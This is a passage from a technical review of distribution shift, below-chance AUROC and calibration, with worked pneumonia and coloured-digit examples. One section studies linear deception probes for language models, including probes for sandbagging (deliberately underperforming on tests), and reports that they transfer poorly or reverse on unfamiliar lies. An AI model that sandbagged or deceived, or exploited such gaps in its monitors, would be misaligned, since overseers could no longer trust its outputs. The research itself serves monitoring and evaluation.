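A reversed feature takes a model's ranking below chance only if it outweighs the stable features. In a second example from Kamath and colleagues, the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and the colour only 75% or 80% of the time, so the best predictor gives more weight to the digit. When the colour's agreement drops to 10%, accuracy stays at 90% and AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.83, which is still above chance.

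### Is it a mistake to use the colour?

A developer who expects new images to resemble the training images has good reason to use the colour, since it lowers the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.11. Even some risk of reversal doesn't change this. In a choice between the two predictors, the one that uses colour has the better expected Brier score as long as the chance of a reversal to 10% agreement is below about one in five. A model can therefore end up below the floor after a reasonable decision and bad luck. (Whether any predictor can guarantee the floor is a separate question, which depends on what the training data leave open.)

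The training data can also contain signs that a relation is unstable. Here, the colour agrees with the label more often in one training set than in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues designed a training method that penalises reliance on such features, and it achieved 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% on the test images. But the method isn't dependable. In the second example from Kamath and colleagues, a simplified form of it produces a predictor that does worse than an ordinarily trained one when the colours reverse.

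The developer's defence also assumes that the spurious feature adds information. Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks in which it adds none, because the stable features completely determine the label. In one task, a linear classifier had to separate low digits from high ones using features that allowed perfect separation. The researchers added a background value that matched the label in 50% to 100% of training images and in none of the test images. Test accuracy fell as the proportion of matching training images rose.

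"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" traces classifiers' reliance on a spurious feature to two kinds of imbalance that the spurious correlation creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical. It proves that linear classifiers ignore the feature in easy tasks that have neither imbalance. Performance on the source data doesn't justify relying on the feature in easy tasks, because a predictor that ignored it would have done just as well there.

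### Accuracy can fall below a baseline without a reversal

The floor is easier to misapply when the measure is accuracy. The shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, and a predictor answers "pneumonia" whenever the shadow is present and "no pneumonia" otherwise. At a hospital where 34% of patients have pneumonia, this predictor is right 87% of the time, and always answering "no pneumonia" is right 66% of the time. At a hospital where 1% have it, the predictor is right 90% of the time, and always answering "no pneumonia" is right 99% of the time.

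The predictor now performs worse than the baseline, but it still ranks patients as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.85 at both hospitals. Label shift changes the proportion of patients who are ill but not the distribution of scores among ill patients or among healthy ones, and AUROC depends only on those two distributions.

Accuracy also depends on the cut-off that turns a score into an answer. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC because poorly calibrated probabilities can make a cut-off unsuitable. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) adds that a cut-off never means the same thing on a new distribution as it does on the training distribution. A new cut-off may therefore be enough to fix an accuracy below 50%, whereas an AUROC below 0.5 shows that the scores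 tend to rank the two classes in the wrong order.

### Reversals in real datasets

Arjovsky and colleagues built coloured MNIST so that ordinary training would fail. Researchers have disputed whether models trained on real data often fail in the same way, by relying on features whose correlation with the label reverses on the target. If they did, the best models on the source should sometimes be the worst on the target. Several large comparisons found instead that models with higher accuracy on the source usually have higher accuracy on the target.

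In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this inverse pattern in Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose. The pattern became much clearer when they added models trained with a special method that pushed them towards different features.

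In the same data, the inverse correlation disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained the ordinary way for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. They found inverse correlations of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

A falling trend in target accuracy is weaker evidence than below-chance accuracy, since accuracy can fall from model to model while staying well above 50%. The trend does show that, in real images, features that help on the source can hurt on the target. A developer who picks the model with the best source accuracy may therefore pick the one that relies most on such features.

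Results for a whole target set can hide a stronger effect in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across models, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86. They then used an optimisation method to search for target images on which the correlation was negative, and found 55,000, or 77% of the set, with a correlation of −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. In PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest such subset covered only 6% of the target images.

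Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another, so reusing the same models doesn't explain the result. But the search used the labels. For any imperfect predictor, someone who knows the labels can collect the misranked cases and report an AUROC of zero. The floor therefore makes sense only for groups that someone could define without knowing the labels, such as the patients of one hospital.

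### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

The clearest recent reversals come from monitors for language models. A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. Developers hope that probes can flag deceptive answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for such probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

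A 2026 test applied the approach to five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and three of Apollo's datasets. The datasets cover roleplaying dialogues in which a character has a reason to lie, insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). On unseen examples from the dataset they were trained on, the probes had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Training on each dataset and testing on the other two gave 30 transfers, which had a mean AUROC of 0.468, with 11 below 0.5.

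Transfer from roleplaying to sandbagging reversed the ranking in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 transfers average 0.52, so the near-chance overall mean combines this strong reversal with transfers that are close to chance on average.

Sampling error can't explain the reversal, because the sandbagging set has 932 dialogues. But the five models were all given the same responses, written by the 70-billion-parameter model, so their agreement is closer to one observation about a pair of datasets than to five independent ones. The datasets also differ in format, since one consists of free dialogue and the other of multiple-choice answers. Probes trained on the sandbagging set separated its two classes almost perfectly even in the smallest model, which suggests that they could use some superficial cue.

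*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found a similar mixture with different data and a different model family, Gemma 3, in four sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. One dataset had factual questions that the model was told to answer honestly or with a lie. Another had roleplay, and a third came from MASK, a benchmark in which a model under pressure contradicts its beliefs. When probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, AUROC was at least 0.98. Across the 24 transfers between datasets, AUROC averaged 0.52 and was below 0.5 in 11.

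The lowest, 0.147, comes from transferring a probe from factual questions to MASK in the largest model. The same transfer gave 0.217 and 0.215 in the two smallest models but 0.753 in the 12-billion-parameter model. A developer who had seen the reversal in the smaller models and flipped the scores for the 12-billion-parameter model would have pushed a useful probe below chance.

Probes read activations from one layer of the network, and Kumar tested whether the failures came from using the wrong layer. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the target data did not help on average, so Kumar attributes the failures to different kinds of deception lying along different directions in activation space. This explains the loss of accuracy better than the reversals, because if two directions were unrelated, one might expect an AUROC near 0.5, not below it.

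A possible explanation is that the honest and deceptive examples in any one dataset also differ in style, length or format. A direction unrelated to deception can then separate them quite well, but whether it gives the deceptive examples higher scores is a matter of chance. This would explain why the average in both tests was near 0.5 while individual results were far above and far below it.

In other recent studies, detectors mostly stay above chance on new data. Kirch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, compared probes for eight behaviours and found that deception probes lost the most AUROC on data from a new domain, though a reduced AUROC can still be above chance. When Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned language models to detect lies, AUROC was 0.95 on familiar types of lie and about 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Bajwa and Poesio tested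 several probe designs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and their best results on new data were 0.992 on one dataset and 0.706 on roleplaying.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) pose the most direct challenge in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They used the same roleplaying and sandbagging data and one of the same five models, Llama-3.1-8B, but got 0.606 where the other test got 0.157. They read the activations about halfway through the network, at the layer that had transferred best in earlier work, whereas the other test read them a little over a quarter of the way through. They also left out ambiguous responses and standardised the activations. Any of these differences might matter. The reversal therefore depends on the particular probe and pair of datasets, and does not show that lies told in roleplay and in sandbagging have opposite representations.

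An average above chance can also hide a reversal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard probe on ten datasets. Its mean AUROC was 0.689, but on a part of MASK it was 0.374. Training the probe with instructions about lying under pressure raised that figure to 0.697. Those instructions were identified by testing many alternatives on that same dataset, so finding the improvement required target labels.

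Transfer seems to work best when the lies look alike. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject and tested on lies about another had an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. But all the lies followed the same template, which the probes may have learned to recognise. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than the type of lie did.

More varied training data can help with changes of style. Kumar had the largest Gemma model answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk and slang, and the ordinary probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485. Probes also trained on four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four. Part of that gain came from switching to a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.92.

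### Below chance with no shift at all

An AUROC below 0.5 does not prove that anything has reversed, or even that the distribution has changed. Small samples are one reason. If scores have no relation to the label, the AUROC on a test set with m positive and n negative cases varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With ten cases of each kind, the standard deviation of AUROC at chance is 0.13, so about one test in twenty scores below 0.24 or above 0.76. Accuracy varies in the same way. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide to brain-imaging research, cites work by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached up to 70% accuracy on small two-class datasets with meaningless labels. For the sandbagging dataset, with 420 deceptive and 512 honest dialogues, the standard deviation is 0.019. The five reversed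 results are 12 to 18 standard deviations below 0.5.

Leave-one-out cross-validation can also push results systematically below chance. Researchers with little data often use this method, which trains a model on all cases but one, predicts the left-out case, and repeats this for every case. Suppose there are twenty patients, ten of them ill, and the features contain no information. A sensible model then outputs the share of ill patients in its training data. When the left-out patient is ill, nine of the other nineteen are ill, so the model outputs 0.47. When the left-out patient is healthy, ten of the other nineteen are ill, so it outputs 0.53. Every healthy patient gets a higher score than every ill one, so the AUROC is zero, and a model that predicts the more common label in its training data is wrong every time.

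Leave-one-out testing that retrains a model for each held-out case and pools the predictions gives a constant predictor an AUROC of 0, the worst possible score, instead of the 0.5 it should get. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe’er and Korem, 2025) measured how far this affects ordinary models. On random data, logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.23. Two methods that were more flexible, and stayed less close to the average label, had 0.48. Across 49 real public datasets, leave-one-out testing gave several logistic regression models an AUROC of 0.

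Austin and colleagues correct the problem by also removing from each training set a random case with the opposite label to the left-out case. In the example, every model then trains on nine ill and nine healthy patients and outputs 0.5. On random data, the correction brought the AUROC of logistic regression back to about 0.5. On the 49 public datasets, no model scored below 0.4.

Splitting a dataset once can cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about one country, five true and five false, and a random split puts eight in the training set. If five of those eight are true, both test statements are false. A probe that has learned to associate the country's name with truth will get both wrong. The effect fades as the number of statements per country grows.

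### How to test for a real reversal

The simplest precaution is to train the model once and test it, unchanged, on target cases that played no part in training. This rules out the leave-one-out effect, and the formula above then shows how much of the result could be luck. The formula assumes independent cases, so several scans of one patient should not count as several cases.

When data are too scarce for a separate test set, a permutation test can show what the whole procedure produces without any signal. The classifiers in *Multivariate decoding of cerebral blood flow measures in a clinical model* distinguished brain scans taken before surgery from scans taken after it. The researchers repeated the entire leave-one-out procedure 1,000 times, each time shuffling the labels within the limits of the study design, to test whether the real accuracy was unusually high. A test for a reversal would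 check whether it was unusually low. In that test, a logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.23 on meaningless data would look ordinary, because the shuffled datasets would give similar values.

Testing many combinations will also tend to produce false alarms. With 30 transfers and a 5% threshold, one or two should look significant by luck. A good check is to divide the labelled target cases in two, use one half to decide whether to flip the scores, and measure the AUROC of the chosen version on the other half. If the reversal is real, the flipped scores will have an AUROC clearly above 0.5 there. Labels coded the wrong way round would also pass this check, so it helps to read a few of the highest-scored cases.

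Finding out why some probes failed on sandbagging takes a different experiment. Someone could rewrite the multiple-choice answers as free dialogue, keep the labels, and run those probes again. If the AUROC rose above 0.5, the multiple-choice format would be the likely cause.

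## What to predict when the training data do not settle the answer

A developer who has no labels from the target and assumes nothing about the shift can guarantee an AUROC of at least 0.5 only by giving every case the same score, and even that does not guarantee calibration. To do better, the developer has to assume something about which shifts are possible or how likely they are. The developer can then choose predictions that minimise either the worst-case loss or the average loss, and the two methods can give the same patient different scores.

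### Every informative ranking can fail

Suppose a predictor gives three patients at a new hospital scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to label them so that at least one is ill and one is healthy. The AUROC is 1 in two of these, 0.5 in two and 0 in two. It is 0, for example, if only the patient with the score of 0.2 is ill.

For any number of patients, if at least two of the scores differ, some labelling gives the model an AUROC of 0. This happens when everyone who scores below a cutoff between two different scores is ill and everyone else is healthy, because every ill patient then scores lower than every healthy one. Howard (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, calls such a model a perfect inverse classifier. A constant score avoids this, since its AUROC is 0.5 under every labelling.

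No predictor can beat chance on average over all labellings. Swapping the ill and healthy labels turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. Each labelling can therefore be paired with its opposite, and the two AUROCs average 0.5.

Training data cannot rule out the bad labellings unless something connects the data to the target. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by counting labellings, a version of the No Free Lunch argument. If there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the training data reveal the labels of m inputs, then k^(n−m) complete labellings fit the data. For any unseen input, each label appears in exactly 1/k of them. Someone who considers all labellings equally likely must therefore give each label of an unseen input a probability of 1/k, however much training data there is.

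In one example, a function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But a cubic formula, using arithmetic modulo 19, fits the same three points and maps 0 to 9. It is reasonable to prefer the simpler rule, but the three points do not justify that preference.

Even unlimited unlabelled cases from the target do not settle the answer. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for predictors that output a set of plausible labels. The proof uses two targets with identical inputs but different labels. A predictor that never sees target labels behaves the same way on both, so to be reliable on both, it must output larger sets than necessary on one of them.

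A standard bound on target error shows what is missing. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, writes it as

target error ≤ source error + λ + discrepancy

The discrepancy compares the inputs of the two distributions, so a developer can estimate it without target labels. λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in a chosen family achieves. A developer generally cannot estimate λ without target labels.

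We can compute the bound for the one-feature pneumonia predictor. Let the family contain the predictor itself, its reverse, and the two rules that give everyone the same answer. Half of the X-rays are portable at every hospital, so the discrepancy is zero. At the hospital with 60% agreement, λ is 0.1 + 0.4, and the bound is 0.6, compared with an actual error of 0.4. At the hospital with 10% agreement, λ is 1 and the bound is 1.1, which allows any error at all. Stavropoulos shows that a different training objective removes the source error from the bound, but λ is unavoidable in the worst case. (Some related methods may decline to output a predictor when they cannot certify one.)

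Assuming covariate shift, meaning that p(y|x) stays the same while the inputs change, is not enough to settle the answer. If no patient over 70 appeared in the training data, this assumption does not constrain the labels of patients over 70. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that learning can fail under covariate shift unless the training and test distributions also have similar inputs and some classifier in the family does well on both.

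### No score is calibrated under every shift

A constant score loses its calibration when the positive rate changes, and no other predictor can guarantee calibration either. Calibration requires a score of 1 for everyone if all patients in the target are ill, and a score of 0 if all are healthy. With a constant score of 0.5, the calibration error is never more than 0.5, which is the best possible guarantee.

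Calibrated confidence is easier to guarantee than calibrated scores. At a score of 0.5 the two answers tie, and a predictor that breaks the tie with a coin toss is right half of the time on average, whatever the labels are. Its confidence is also 0.5, and therefore calibrated under every shift, although the answers are worthless. (Neural networks sometimes drift towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs without anyone designing them to.)

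Other types of forecast also have equivalents of the constant predictor. In Han and colleagues' setting, a rule that returns every label always includes the right one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) notes that when forecasts are sets of probability distributions, a rule that always returns the set of all distributions counts as calibrated.

### Preparing for the worst case

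Log loss is a common way to evaluate a predicted probability. It is −ln of the probability given to the correct label, so lower is better. Predicting a 0.9 probability of illness gives a loss of 0.105 if the patient is ill and 2.303 if the patient is healthy. Predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 in both cases. Any other prediction gives a loss above 0.693 for one of the two labels, so 0.5 has the smallest worst-case loss when nothing is known.

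When something is known, the worst-case answer can be less extreme. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, start from a set of distributions that might be true. The entropy of a distribution P with probabilities p(x) is

H(P) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The entropy of a distribution P is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows P, so it measures how unpredictable the outcome is. If a set of distributions is closed and convex (it contains its own limits and every mixture of its members), then under very general conditions the forecast with the smallest worst-case log loss over the set is the member with the highest entropy.

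For example, suppose a hospital knows that 20% of its patients have pneumonia and that half of all patients have a portable X-ray, but not how the pneumonia cases divide between portable and other X-rays. The highest-entropy forecast is 0.2 for everyone. Its average log loss is 0.500 nats per patient however the cases divide, because the loss depends only on the total number of cases. A forecast of 0.3 for portable X-rays and 0.1 for the others has an average loss of 0.468 if those rates are right, but 0.603 if the true rates are reversed.

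Grünwald and Dawid use the term "equalizer rule" for a forecast that has the same expected loss under every distribution in the set. This property gives a short proof that forecasting 0.2 for everyone minimizes the worst-case expected loss. If the true rate is 20% in both groups, no forecast has a lower expected loss than 0.2 for everyone, so every other forecast has an expected loss of at least 0.500 in that case. The expected loss of the 0.2 forecast is at most 0.500 under every distribution in the set.

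The forecast that minimizes the worst-case loss is usually calibrated in only one of the possible cases. If a hospital knows only that 20% to 40% of its patients are ill, this forecast is 0.4, the end of the range nearer to 0.5, and it is calibrated only if the rate is 40%. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows the same pattern under log loss, where the worst-case distribution has the same label probabilities as the classifier that minimizes the worst-case loss.

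Grünwald and Dawid describe themselves as philosophically neutral and do not recommend the principle. They warn that worst-case methods have their own problems and that maximising entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

### Scaling confidence by the density ratio

*Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) applies this idea to covariate shift. It sets up a game in which one player predicts the label probabilities and an opponent then chooses the true ones to maximize the log loss on the target. The opponent's choice must match certain statistics of the source data, such as the average product of each feature and the label. The solution has the highest entropy on the target among all predictors that match those statistics.

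This classifier depends on the density ratio, which is how common an input is in the source divided by how common it is in the target. With two possible labels, the log-odds of the score s, meaning ln(s/(1 − s)), are

log-odds = (p_source(x) / p_target(x)) · w(x)

where w(x) is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the weights give a patient a score of 0.9 when the ratio is 1, so that the odds are 9 to 1. At a ratio of 0.5 the odds become the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, and the score is 0.75.

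| Density ratio | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

For fixed weights, the ratio changes the confidence but never the answer. A score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 unless the ratio is zero. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) makes this point for a wider family of such methods. The ratio can also cause overconfidence. In the first row of the table, a patient who is typical of the source but rare in the target gets a more extreme score. The paper's method prevents this by capping the multiplier at 1.

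Training adjusts the weights until the source statistics match again, which can cancel the scaling. If the statistics include the share of ill patients at every input, the classifier has to reproduce the source probabilities wherever there are training cases, whatever the ratio. The scaling affects the predicted probabilities when the statistics do not fully determine them.

Liu and Ziebart compared their classifier with two alternatives on four public datasets, drawing 50 biased training samples from each. One alternative was ordinary logistic regression, and the other gave more weight to training cases typical of the target, a standard correction for covariate shift. Always predicting 0.5 gives a log loss of exactly 1 in base 2. The new classifier significantly beat this baseline on all four datasets, while both alternatives did significantly worse than it on three. On the fourth, which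 concerned nursery school applications, the alternatives did better than the new classifier because the patterns they had learned carried over to the target. Liu and Ziebart conclude that their approach is "not a panacea".

Liu and Ziebart's later paper, *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), identifies a more basic problem. When inputs have many dimensions, the method can become so conservative that its predictions are nearly uniform and therefore uninformative. For example, suppose a patient has several independent features, each with a density ratio of 0.9. With ten features, the ratios multiply to 0.35 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.68. With fifty, they multiply to 0.005 and the score becomes 0.503. The predictor then loses almost all its confidence, even if most of the features have nothing to do with the disease.

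One remedy is to use more source statistics, which leaves the opponent less freedom. In a two-dimensional example in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017), adding higher powers of the features lowered the target log loss from 0.74 to 0.53.

The classifier also assumes covariate shift. In the one-feature example, half of the X-rays at each hospital are portable, so the density ratio is always 1. The classifier would keep its scores of 0.9 and 0.1 even at the hospital where the relation has reversed, because its opponent is not allowed to change p(y|x) between hospitals.

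### Averaging over possible shifts

A Bayesian forecaster gives each possible shift a probability and averages over them. Suppose the relation between portable X-rays and pneumonia holds at a new hospital with probability 0.75, so that the feature agrees with the label in 90% of cases. Otherwise it reverses, and they agree in 10%. A patient with a portable X-ray then has pneumonia with probability

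0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

By the same reasoning, the score for any other X-ray is 0.3. The table gives the average log loss per patient, in natural logarithms.

| Scores | Relation holds | Relation reverses | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 2.083 | 0.764 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.441 | 1.119 | 0.611 |
| 0.5 for all | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The original scores have a higher expected loss than a constant prediction, because confident scores incur a large loss if the relation reverses. They would beat the constant only if the relation held with a probability above 79%. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 have the lowest expected loss of any predictor that uses this feature. But their AUROC is 0.9 if the relation holds and 0.1 if it reverses, so they have a 25% probability of ranking patients far worse than chance.

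These scores are calibrated across many new hospitals, in that 70% of the patients who score 0.7 have pneumonia. *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features* (2007) proves more generally that Bayesian predictions are calibrated on average over both the data and the unknown parameters, provided that the parameters follow the assumed probabilities. At any single hospital, however, the share is either 90% or 10%, so the calibration error is either 0.2 or 0.6. The forecaster knows in advance that 0.7 will be wrong there, but not whether it will be too high or too low.

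Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, when the order of events carries no information, forecasters who never learn the outcomes expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. This condition fails for patients at the new hospital, because one patient's diagnosis would be evidence about whether the relation has reversed, and therefore about every other patient's diagnosis.

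With feedback, the forecaster can update its predictions. If the first patient's diagnosis contradicts the feature, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the relation holds from 0.75 to 0.25. The score for the next portable X-ray drops from 0.7 to 0.3, which reverses the ranking. If the first diagnosis agrees with the feature, the score rises to 0.87.

Feedback also limits the total extra log loss. An ideal Bayesian forecaster who learns each outcome before the next forecast loses at most ln(1/w) more in total than someone who knew the true relation from the start, where w is the probability the forecaster initially gave that relation. If the relation has reversed, w is 0.25 and the limit is 1.39, however many patients there are. Without labels, the extra loss is 0.79 for every patient, so the total exceeds that limit after two patients. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that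 a predictor that only approximates the Bayesian one can do much worse in a situation to which it gave little weight, although the approximation matters much less on average.

Even with feedback, a forecaster can expect to be calibrated and turn out not to be. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves that forecasters whose probabilities are coherent expect to be calibrated. In reply, Oakes (1985) proves that no prior is self-calibrating, meaning that none gives calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of events.

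### Choosing between the two standards

For the same two possibilities, the worst-case standard gives everyone a score of 0.5. It ignores how likely each possibility is, so the score would still be 0.5 if the chance of a reversal were one in a thousand, whereas the Bayesian score would be 0.899. A developer who uses the worst-case standard therefore has to decide which shifts to leave out, and this decision can matter as much as a choice of probabilities. If the developer can rule out agreement below 60%, for example, the worst-case scores are 0.6 and 0.4. These scores meet the chance floor at every hospital that remains possible, but they are underconfident wherever agreement is higher than 60%.

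To apply the Bayesian standard, a developer needs a source for the 0.75. It might come from experience, if the relation held at 15 of 20 earlier hospitals, but this assumes that the new hospital resembles those. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that No Free Lunch applies here too, meaning that past problems give no information about the next one without some prior preference. They propose favouring explanations that a short computer program can express, given the information already available. But the 0.75 does not have to be exact. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 do better on average than a constant if the relation holds at more than 63% of new hospitals.

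*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise that minimises a chosen quantile of the loss across the possible targets, so that the predictor does well with high probability. In the hospital example, a developer who wants a low loss with 70% probability can ignore reversals and output 0.9, but one who wants it with 80% probability has to account for them and output 0.5. The output changes abruptly because there are only two possible relations.

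The average loss is a natural measure of overall performance for a company that sells a predictor to hundreds of hospitals. But a predictor with a good average loss can still mislead doctors at a quarter of those hospitals, and patients there gain nothing from good results elsewhere. Requiring the chance floor to hold at every hospital means accepting the worst-case standard and, in this example, a useless predictor. It seems more sensible to check the floor with a few labelled patients at each hospital than to guarantee it before any are available.

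### Which features carry over

Assumptions about particular features can make the choice easier. In the two-bit version of the coloured digits, a developer might assume that the digit's relation to the label will stay the same but that the colour's relation could change in any way. The predictor with the lowest worst-case log loss then uses only the digit, with scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Its log loss stays at 0.562 and it remains calibrated whatever happens to the colour.

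This safety has a price. If nothing changes, the best predictor that also uses the colour has a log loss of 0.354.

Liu and Ziebart (2017) improved their robust classifier with a similar assumption, that some features would carry over to the new data. They used English documents in six categories, along with machine translations into four other languages. For example, they might train the classifier on the English and French versions and test it on the German and French ones. A uniform guess among six categories has a base-2 log loss of 2.58. Across four such tests, the original classifier scored between 2.38 and 2.54, barely better than guessing. With the added assumption, it scored between 1.69 and 1.96. Logistic regression, which assumes that every feature carries over, scored between 6.5 and 12.7.

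Other assumptions about the shift also give guarantees. Under pure label shift, the AUROC stays the same, and the developer needs only an estimate of the new positive rate to restore calibration. If the developer knows which causal mechanisms stay the same, the methods in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) can bound a predictor's worst-case error on the target, even when the data do not determine that error exactly.

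A developer cannot always tell from unlabelled data whether a correction based on such an assumption will help. Ben-David and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that look identical to a developer who has no target labels. Giving more weight to training cases that are typical of the target greatly improves the predictor on one task in each pair and makes it much worse on the other.

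## Keeping probabilities calibrated under shift

Whether a calibrated predictor stays calibrated on a new distribution depends on what has changed. Under label shift, a single correction restores calibration. Under covariate shift, scores that equal the true probability for every input stay calibrated, but scores that are right only on average may not. Under concept shift, restoring calibration requires labeled cases from the target distribution.

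### Which distributions the demand covers

A hospital that buys a predictor needs it to be calibrated on its own patients. A company that sells the predictor to ten hospitals may want it to be calibrated at each of them. It would then also be calibrated on any mixture of the ten, as Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. If, at every hospital, 70% of the patients who score 0.7 are ill, the same is true when we pool patients from several hospitals. But a predictor can be calibrated on the pooled patients without being calibrated at each hospital, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

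The strictest requirement is that a model stay calibrated under every reweighting of the source, meaning on every target population with the same kinds of patients in different proportions and the same risk for each kind. Only a model that outputs the true p(y|x) for every input can meet this requirement. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.7 for some patients whose true risk is 0.9. A hospital that treats only those patients is a reweighting of the source, and the model is miscalibrated there.

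### Covariate shift: right for each patient or right on average

A covariate shift that brings in no new kinds of patients only reweights the source population, so a predictor that outputs the true p(y|x) stays calibrated. Ordinary calibration is a weaker property. Suppose a predictor gives a score of 0.7 to 100 patients at the source hospital, of whom 50 are older with a risk of 0.9 and 50 are younger with a risk of 0.5. About 70 of the 100 are ill, so the score is calibrated even though it pools two age groups with different risks.

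At a hospital with only younger patients, half of those who score 0.7 are ill, so the score is too high by 0.2. If 80% of the patients with that score at another hospital are younger and 20% are older, the share who are ill is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 58%.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* proves that a model avoids this problem if and only if, among patients with the same score, the average true risk is the same on the source and the target. In the example, the new hospital can differ from the old one in any other way, as long as half of the patients who score 0.7 are older. So a covariate shift doesn't always damage calibration, but testing overall calibration on the source can't show whether it will.

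### Label shift: one correction for every score

Suppose that pneumonia becomes rarer but looks the same on an X-ray. If a share r of the source patients is ill and the score s is calibrated there, Bayes' rule gives

s/(1 − s) = [p(score | ill) / p(score | healthy)] · r/(1 − r)

Label shift does not change how ill or healthy patients score, so the ratio in square brackets stays the same. If the share of ill patients becomes r′, only the last factor changes, and taking logarithms gives the correction:

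new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(r′/(1 − r′)) − ln(r/(1 − r))

For example, suppose a predictor trained on a population where 50% of patients were ill gives a score of 0.8, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If it is then used in a population where 20% are ill, the prior odds of illness fall from 1 to 0.25. The corrected odds are 1 to 1, so the corrected score is 0.5.

This derivation needs only scores that are calibrated on the source. The correction works under any label shift even for the predictor that pools older and younger patients, which would fail under some covariate shifts.

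The developer still has to know r′, and can estimate it without labels if the shift is a label shift. For example, the shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. If 24% of X-rays at the new hospital show it, then 0.8r′ + 0.1(1 − r′) = 0.24, so r′ is 0.2. Lipton and colleagues' method does the same calculation with a classifier's predictions instead of the shadow. But if a new scanner produces more shadows in healthy patients, the calculation overestimates r′ and the correction makes every score too high.

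### Concept shift: source data cannot help

At the hospital where the feature agrees with the label 60% of the time, the one-feature pneumonia predictor should output 0.6 for a portable X-ray instead of 0.9. With more source data, or a better calibration method applied to source data, it would still output 0.9.

Unlabelled target data do not remove the problem, because two targets can have the same inputs but different labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that if 25% of labels are positive in one such target and 75% in the other, any method without target labels has a calibration error of at least 0.25 on at least one of them.

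Researchers cannot assume that most real shifts are covariate shifts. *Beyond reweighting* examined data from 13 panels of participants on four hypotheses and found that differences in covariates were not enough to explain the differences between panels. The analysis concerned effect estimates, not calibration, but methods that reweight source data depend on the same assumption of covariate shift.

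### Temperature scaling

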